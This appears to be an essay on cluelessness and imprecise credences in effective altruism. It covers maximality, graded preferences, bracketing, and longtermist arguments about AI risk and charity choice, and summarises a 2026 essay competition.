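- *Small Improvements*: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, there is a version of it that is better for one person, or worse for one person, and equally good for everyone else, and that is still incomparable with both.

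Let a and b be incomparable lives, and let a⁺ be a slightly better version of a. A fair coin determines what happens to two people.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | a | b | a⁺ | b |
| Second person | b | a | a | b |

Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1, because both outcomes of Lottery 2 are incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1. But Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better, because it gives the first person an even chance of a⁺ or b instead of a or b, and the second person's chances are the same in both lotteries. If we accept the principles, we must deny that a and b are incomparable.

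This does not directly threaten Mogensen's argument. Everyone knows the probability of heads, and the incomparability is between the lives. Mogensen's agent could have a complete ranking of outcomes, by total welfare for instance, and still find acts incomparable because she has no exact probabilities for their outcomes. With some further assumptions, Tarsney and colleagues extend completeness from outcomes to lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, but those probabilities are also precise.

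Maximality does violate an analogous principle for acts, which may seem plausible. According to this principle, Negative Dominance, a coin toss between two acts is preferable to a third act only if at least one of the two is. Under maximality, the agent prefers the coin toss worth 50 to the sure 40 but prefers neither bet to the sure 40. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, independence and negative dominance*, shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with the standard Independence axiom, on which mixing two options with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. Maximality satisfies Independence, and giving up Negative Dominance may be necessary to keep that axiom.

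Tarsney and colleagues also suggest a weaker principle that defenders of incomparability could accept. On this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The coin toss meets the analogous condition for acts, since on every function at least one of the bets is worth more than 40, though not necessarily the same bet each time. That seems enough to make the preference reasonable.

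DiGiovanni replies to Hare, and to Tarsney and colleagues, that such principles do not show which act has the better expected consequences, and so cannot justify preferring it. This is a fair answer to someone who wants a reason to choose a particular act. It is less effective against a proof that incomparability conflicts with principles we accept, but he doesn't need to answer that proof if it does not apply to incomparability that comes from credences.

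### Tossing a coin

Elliott Thornley uses the coin toss to argue that imprecise agents can rule some acts out. The example generalises to any case with finitely many acts and a representor that is closed and includes every average of its members. In such cases, if an act is not best on any function in the representor, some random mixture of acts beats it on every function. So, as Troffaes notes, maximality and the liberal rule coincide if the agent can randomise. This makes the third charity more important, because a suitable lottery between AMF and a family-planning charity might beat Make-A-Wish on every function even if neither charity did so alone.

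Thornley concludes that we should avoid acts that are best on no function and choose one that is uniquely best on some function. He offers a test for finding the acts to avoid. For giving $5 to Make-A-Wish to be the best act, it would have to be better than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflecting on our present evidence could convince us of that. A commenter pointed out that the three amounts might be tied, and an act that is tied for best on some function is not ruled out. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work and instead asked directly whether reflection could lead us to judge an act best, or equal best, among everything we could do. He still thinks the answer for his own gift to Make-A-Wish is no, but admits that this is much harder to establish.

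Jesse Clifton, who judged the competition with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, has other doubts, some of which Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results*. He thinks that being uniquely best on one function gives an act little support, since the act may be terrible on another. Working for a relatively responsible AI lab could be best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI is best on another. Clifton also doubts that we can tell which acts are best on some function, given how many policies are open to us. And he dislikes having to prefer a mixture to an option when neither of the mixture's components is preferable to that option, because the preference disappears as soon as the coin lands. Thornley answers that we sometimes have good reason to prefer mixtures, for example when we toss a coin to decide fairly which of two people gets a benefit. But fairness is irrelevant to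 the choice between the bets and the sure 40, so this example shows only that Clifton's principle has exceptions.

### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality gives a single function a veto. Suppose that an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges over [−ε, 1,000,000], where ε is as small as you like. The act might add a nanosecond of torture or prevent a lifetime of it, and maximality still permits doing nothing. If a trivial piece of evidence then moves the lower end from −ε to +ε, the agent goes from having no preference at all to a full one. Vinding thinks preference should come in degrees. When an act's expected value, relative to doing nothing, runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, he suggests that the degree to which it is better is

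D = (l + u) / (u − l).

This is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width. It is almost 1 in the torture case and 0 when the range is symmetrical about zero.

The comparison between the two charities is much less lopsided. When the change in extinction risk ran from −10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵, AMF's advantage over Make-A-Wish ran from −8.33 to 11.67 lives. Applying the formula gives a degree of about 0.17 in favour of AMF. But if the greatest possible rise in risk were 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead, the degree would be about −0.03, slightly in favour of Make-A-Wish. Clifton thinks the edges of our representors are too fuzzy for us to say whether one act is preferable to another even to some degree. Vinding allows the degrees to be vague, but expects a graded rule to leave far fewer cases unsettled than maximality does.

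To compare two acts in general, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one range from the midpoint of the other, then divides by the sum of their half-widths. If one act is better on every function, he gives it full preference. Clifton objects that the midpoint rule violates independence, here meaning that adding the same background value to both acts shouldn't change which is better. A representor with three functions is enough to show this:

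| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Act B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act A plus background | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Act B plus background | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The background is worth 3 on the second function and 0 on the others. Adding it leaves the difference in value between A and B unchanged on every function, yet it reverses their ranking. Vinding replies that the reversal may be legitimate, because the background affects what we expect of each total outcome. This is hard to accept for the charities, because a donor's preference between them could then depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither donation affects.

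Clifton suggests using the midpoint of the differences between the acts instead, which would favour A both times. But this rule can produce cycles. If three acts are worth (1, 1, −4), (−2, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 0) on three functions, the rule ranks the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. Clifton is not sure that graded preferences need to avoid cycles.

Mogensen thinks Vinding's concerns about maximality are worth taking seriously but is unsure what a graded rule would be. Aldred and Tremlett report that he thinks whether we should prefer one act to another is, on its face, a yes-or-no question. If the degree is 0.17, it is unclear whether the agent may still choose Make-A-Wish. If she must always follow the sign of the degree, the graded rule also has an abrupt jump, at zero. Still, the torture case is a strong reason to think that maximality is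 not a complete account of rational choice.

### From "cannot be ruled out" to "draw no conclusion"

Mogensen says that we cannot rule out maximality and so should avoid any conclusion inconsistent with it. Taken literally, this principle is too strong. If we cannot rule out the liberal rule either, we may not conclude that the sure 40 is permissible, which conflicts with the liberal rule, or that it is impermissible, which conflicts with maximality. Any other rule that we cannot exclude would restrict our conclusions in the same way. If his other premises are true, Mogensen's own inclination to believe the usual rankings of charities would also violate the principle.

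A weaker version is more defensible, and it is all Mogensen needs for his conclusion. Anyone who claims that an impartial donor is rationally required to prefer AMF needs an argument against maximality or another premise. Finding another rule more attractive does not establish the requirement.

A donor who is unsure which rule is right can still have reason to prefer one charity to the other. Maximality permits giving to AMF, and maximising expected value requires it if her best precise guess favours AMF. In that case, AMF is the safer choice. Thornley similarly suggests choosing, among permissible acts, the one that is best on the probabilities you would give if forced to name them. But the safer choice depends on the guess. On the earlier figures, it would be Make-A-Wish if her best guess were that giving to AMF would raise the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵.

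## What follows for longtermism and AI risk

Mogensen conjectures that his result extends to GiveWell's other top charities, which at the time included deworming programmes, vitamin supplements and cash transfers. These charities all improve the health or income of very poor people in the near term, and their effects on extinction risk are just as unclear. An agent who follows the maximality rule would then arguably not need to prefer any of them to Make-A-Wish.

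A donor might respond by funding work aimed directly at the long run, such as reducing the risks from synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. Mogensen doubts that maximality would require this either. We can't observe results over such long periods, so we would have to rely on intuitions, which have a poor record in areas where people can check them. He presents this only as a reason to be sceptical in advance and says the question needs further study. Even if he is right, maximality could still permit work on AI risk.

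### The longtermist reply

Greaves (2020) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a talk to effective altruist students, she describes how GiveWell's analysis of AMF has grown. In 2012 it counted little more than the deaths of young children, but by 2020 it also covered stillbirths, treatment costs and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. It still left out the size of later generations, which she thinks matters far more. If she added her own guesses about population, she might give a fifth of her salary to increasing it, knowing that an equally arbitrary guess would have led her to fund efforts to reduce it. Another donor who guessed the other way would be working directly against her.

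She tentatively favors responding to cluelessness by looking for acts whose long-run effects are easier to judge. She thinks that reducing extinction risk and improving long-lasting political institutions are good candidates. On this view, cluelessness about the long-run effects of bed nets is a reason to become a longtermist.

The reply works only if we know more about the direction of these effects than we do for bed nets. Greaves opens her talk with PlayPumps, children's roundabouts that were meant to pump water in African villages but turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. One commenter responded that longtermist projects are often hard to tell apart from PlayPumps, and that nobody will ever get the kind of feedback that revealed the pumps' problems.

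Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put numbers on the longtermist side. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next hundred years, and that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for figures like these. On their most restricted estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, the number of lives saved for each $100 is

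(10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10¹⁴) / 10⁷ = 100,

where 10⁷ is the number of $100 donations in a billion dollars. By comparison, $100 given to AMF saves about 0.02 young children.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider imprecise credences. They do not think that any reasonable representor contains a probability function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are more confident that this figure would be unreasonable as a precise estimate. This is a good answer to doubts about the size of the effect. A billion dollars spent on AI work needs to reduce the risk by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to save more lives than the number of children AMF would save with the same money, so AI work would still come out ahead if the estimate of 10⁻⁵ were four thousand times too high.

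This answer is weaker against doubts about whether the spending raises or lowers the risk. If the spending slightly raises the risk on even one credence function, the two options are incomparable. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They may be right, but under maximality every credence function would have to favour the spending.

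AI risk has one advantage over other extinction risks as a longtermist cause. If a misaligned AI took control, a vast civilisation might still exist for millions of years, so preventing the takeover would mainly change how well its members live. The case for preventing it doesn't depend on whether it is good for more people to exist. *Axiological Cluelessness (2025)*, a preprint, finds that if we are ignorant enough about whether the long-term future is good on balance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Work against AI takeover avoids only part of this problem, since it presumably also affects the chance that humanity survives.

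### How long the effects last

Even if an intervention succeeds at first, something may later undo its effects. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, one is public health work in poor countries, which yields 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research on preventing pandemics, which might avert an existential catastrophe.

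Let p be the amount by which the research raises the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and v(t) the value that civilisation produces per year at time t after that. The model also includes *exogenous nullifying events*, after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the research succeeded. An asteroid might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, for example. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, the expected value of the research is roughly

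p ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt.

Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of humanity's labour over a thousand years. If all of humanity's labour over that period could change the probability of survival by one percentage point, and each hour contributes equally, then a million dollars changes it by two trillionths of a percentage point, which is the value of p.

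The result then depends mostly on r and on whether humanity settles other star systems. If humanity stays on Earth and v is constant, the integral is about v/r. If civilisation produces ten billion healthy years of life per year, the research is then better than public health only if nullifying events happen less than once every 50 million years. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, value grows with the cube of time and the integral grows with 1/r⁴. In that case, the research is better if r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Published estimates of near-term existential risk are generally at least 0.0001 per year, and the highest is about 0.007, so the result depends heavily on whether the world becomes safer.

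Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism. In the space-settlement model, dividing r by ten makes the research roughly 10,000 times as valuable, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is a tenth of the threshold would be enough to give the research the higher expected value. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and is willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For anyone else, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

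All of this uses precise probabilities, and Tarsney refers readers to Mogensen for a version of the challenge with imprecise ones. The difference matters most for p. Tarsney notes that p could be negative, but assumes that nobody would consider funding the research unless they judged p to be positive. Suppose instead that an agent's representor includes every value of p from −2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A longer or larger future then increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain, and the research and the public health work become harder to compare.

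### Supporting an AI pause

People can easily be unsure whether an AI policy would raise or lower existential risk. A pause in AI development, for example, might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give less careful developers the lead. Suppose an agent's credence that a pause would lower existential risk is [0.45, 0.65], and that a pause that didn't lower the risk would raise it by the same amount. Let V be the value of her support if the pause works. On a credence function that assigns probability p to success, supporting the pause has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V.

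| Option | Expected value at p = 0.45 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the pause | −0.1V | 0 | 0.3V |
| Oppose the pause | 0.1V | 0 | −0.3V |
| Ignore the issue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No option has higher expected value than another on every probability function, so maximality permits all three, however large V is. A precise best guess of 0.55 would favour support, and Vinding's graded measure would favour support to a degree of 0.5 over ignoring the issue.

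Maximality would require her to support the pause if the lower end of the range were 0.51 instead of 0.45, or if a backfire were less than about 82 per cent as bad as success would be good. A campaigner who finds 0.45 too pessimistic can therefore accept imprecise credences and maximality and still think that everyone who cares about the impartial good should support a pause. The dispute is then about AI, and evidence about how earlier pauses or arms-control agreements worked could help resolve it.

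### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues for a stronger conclusion than Mogensen's, first in a series of posts in 2025 and again in June 2026. He holds that impartial concern for the good never justifies preferring any act to any other. His argument starts from *unawareness*, which means that we have failed to conceive of some possible outcomes and conceive of others only coarsely. It has three premises, which DiGiovanni labels normative, conceptual and empirical:

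- *Normative*: to justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would find A better in expectation.
- *Conceptual*: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason for either act, and no reason to call them equal.
- *Empirical*: our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

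Mogensen compares particular charities, while DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every choice, but only with regard to the impartial good. DiGiovanni thinks we can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI safety. He argues that we don't know how good or bad outcomes such as an AI takeover would be compared with the alternatives, or whether a given project makes them more or less likely. If humans stay in control, for example, they might treat other sentient beings well or terribly. When he models an AI safety intervention, the result is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others, and he sees no principled way to weigh them.

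Knowing exactly how a project changes the probabilities might not be enough. Suppose it moves one percentage point of probability from an AI takeover, worth T, to a good future, worth G. By accident it also moves a tenth of a point from the takeover to something worse, worth W. The change in expected value is

0.01(G − T) − 0.001(T − W).

The project does harm in expectation if the drop from T to W is more than ten times the gain from T to G. Someone with only a vague idea of the three futures may not be able to rule that out.

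Greaves and MacAskill reply to the worry about unawareness in their 2021 paper and in a 2025 version. They accept that we are probably missing important considerations, much as a medieval longtermist might have backed the violent spread of Christianity without knowing the value of science. But they compare unawareness to ordinary lack of information, which doesn't make a decision irrational at the time. They say we can add a catch-all state to our model, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and reason as before. They also say their estimates already allow for unawareness.

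DiGiovanni answers that unawareness, unlike ordinary uncertainty, leaves us unable to describe outcomes precisely enough to trade them off against each other. For example, someone has to give the catch-all a value under each act, but its label does not help them choose one. Greaves and MacAskill can still reply that a rough value is better than none, and the disagreement then returns to whether precise best guesses are reasonable.

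Ngo objects that even fairly simple decisions involve imprecise models and unimagined outcomes, yet we are presumably not clueless about them. DiGiovanni's threshold for cluelessness is the point where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks comparisons of impartial good are well past that point, partly because effective altruists keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. The threshold is reasonable, but it is harder to show that every pair of acts is past it, and DiGiovanni admits that disagreements about the empirical premise partly come down to intuitions that are difficult to explain.

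### Heuristics and bracketing

An agent who accepts some of this still has to decide what to do. In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen propose simple decision procedures that may leave out long-run effects. Simple rules can do better than elaborate models when data are poor, because an elaborate model is more likely to fit the noise. DiGiovanni objects that the fact that a rule favours an option doesn't explain why that option is impartially better. We would need a reason to think that the rule tends to favour options with better total consequences.

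*Bracketing*, which Kollin and colleagues developed in 2025, means basing a choice on the consequences we are not clueless about and setting the others aside. An agent who brackets the long-run effects of bed nets holds that they give her no usable reason for or against the donation, without assuming that they cancel out. She still has a reason to save the children who would otherwise die of malaria, so she should choose AMF over Make-A-Wish.

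The result can depend on how she brackets. Aldred and Tremlett report two versions. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest group of people whose combined interests give a clear verdict. In the bottom-up version, she considers each person separately and adds up only the clear verdicts. Suppose that choosing A over B makes Ann worse off by 1 and changes Bob's welfare by x and Carol's by 10 − x, where x runs from −20 to 20 across the representor. The effects on Bob and on Carol are each unclear, but they sum to exactly 10, so the total for all three people is 9. Top-down bracketing therefore favours A. Bottom-up bracketing favours B, because only the effect on Ann is clear.

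Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up version, but an essay that shared second place in the 2026 competition defends it. Its pseudonymous author argues that our reasons to help come from individual people, so a verdict that holds only for an aggregate shouldn't override Ann's complaint. Mogensen replies that the approach depends on how we identify people. In one of the essay's cases, he invents the name "Twiggy" for whoever would have a welfare of 20 if we chose B. Choosing A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, even if we have no idea who Twiggy is.

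DiGiovanni found the essay's defence somewhat persuasive but doubts that the best-motivated kinds of bracketing will guide action. A gift to AMF seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we cannot tell how these effects balance. If we can tell whether the gift is good or bad for even a few far-future people, bracketing no longer leaves only the children whom the nets protect, and we face the original problem again.

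### Research and saving

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that if no current project clearly improves the far future, we could pay for research to find one or save the money until somebody does. They imagine a government fund with a longtermist mission, and note that risky investments earned about 7 per cent a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Even a 90 per cent chance that some future government misuses the fund within a century is a risk of only about 2 per cent a year. Vinding, using his graded rule, also recommends research and flexible resources.

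These seemingly cautious options postpone the same problem. Extra knowledge or money is useful only if the people who use it do more good than harm, and waiting may mean missing a chance that won't return. The commenter who brought up PlayPumps was unsure even about supporting the institute that Greaves directed, because other people might use its research to pursue projects that don't look robustly good. The commenter hoped instead to combine interventions so that their side effects offset each other, for example by pairing AMF with a family-planning charity, but had no suggestion for offsetting AMF's effects on economic growth.

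The objection is weaker against small-scale research that the agent does for herself, since she has some control over how she uses the results. But the research could still change her mind for the worse, and on DiGiovanni's view she cannot assume that her future self will be a better judge of total consequences.

### How the advice depends on the premises

DiGiovanni points out that people who reject his argument should still care where it goes wrong, because different mistakes lead to different priorities.

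| Response to the argument | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reject the normative premise and bracket | Arguably, favour near-term causes |
| Accept the normative premise but trust best guesses about total consequences | Choose whatever looks best after weighing as many far-reaching considerations as possible |
| Accept the normative and conceptual premises but think that some cautious acts escape the empirical one | Save, or do research |
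| Accept all three premises | Let other values decide |

Much work on AI risk would need the second response. DiGiovanni acknowledges arguments that reducing existential risk is the best option even after such a weighing, but he thinks they need to be made much more carefully. Those arguments are not available to a bed-net donor who brackets. An AI safety researcher who relies on best guesses about the far future cannot set aside awkward considerations, such as the treatment of digital minds, merely because they are speculative.

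Some people may work on AI risk only because nobody has proposed a better alternative. DiGiovanni thinks they should say so, even if it wouldn't change what they do now, because they would then be more ready to change course when something better came along.

The Cluelessness Critiques Competition, held on the EA Forum in August 2026, invited critiques of this argument and drew 76 essays. The judges gave Thornley the first prize of $2,500 but did not award a separate prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry, which remains open. They saw some promise in the winning approaches, but the essays did not significantly change their minds. Two of the three judges, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had helped develop the position being criticized, so the panel's verdict is only modest evidence that the objections fail.
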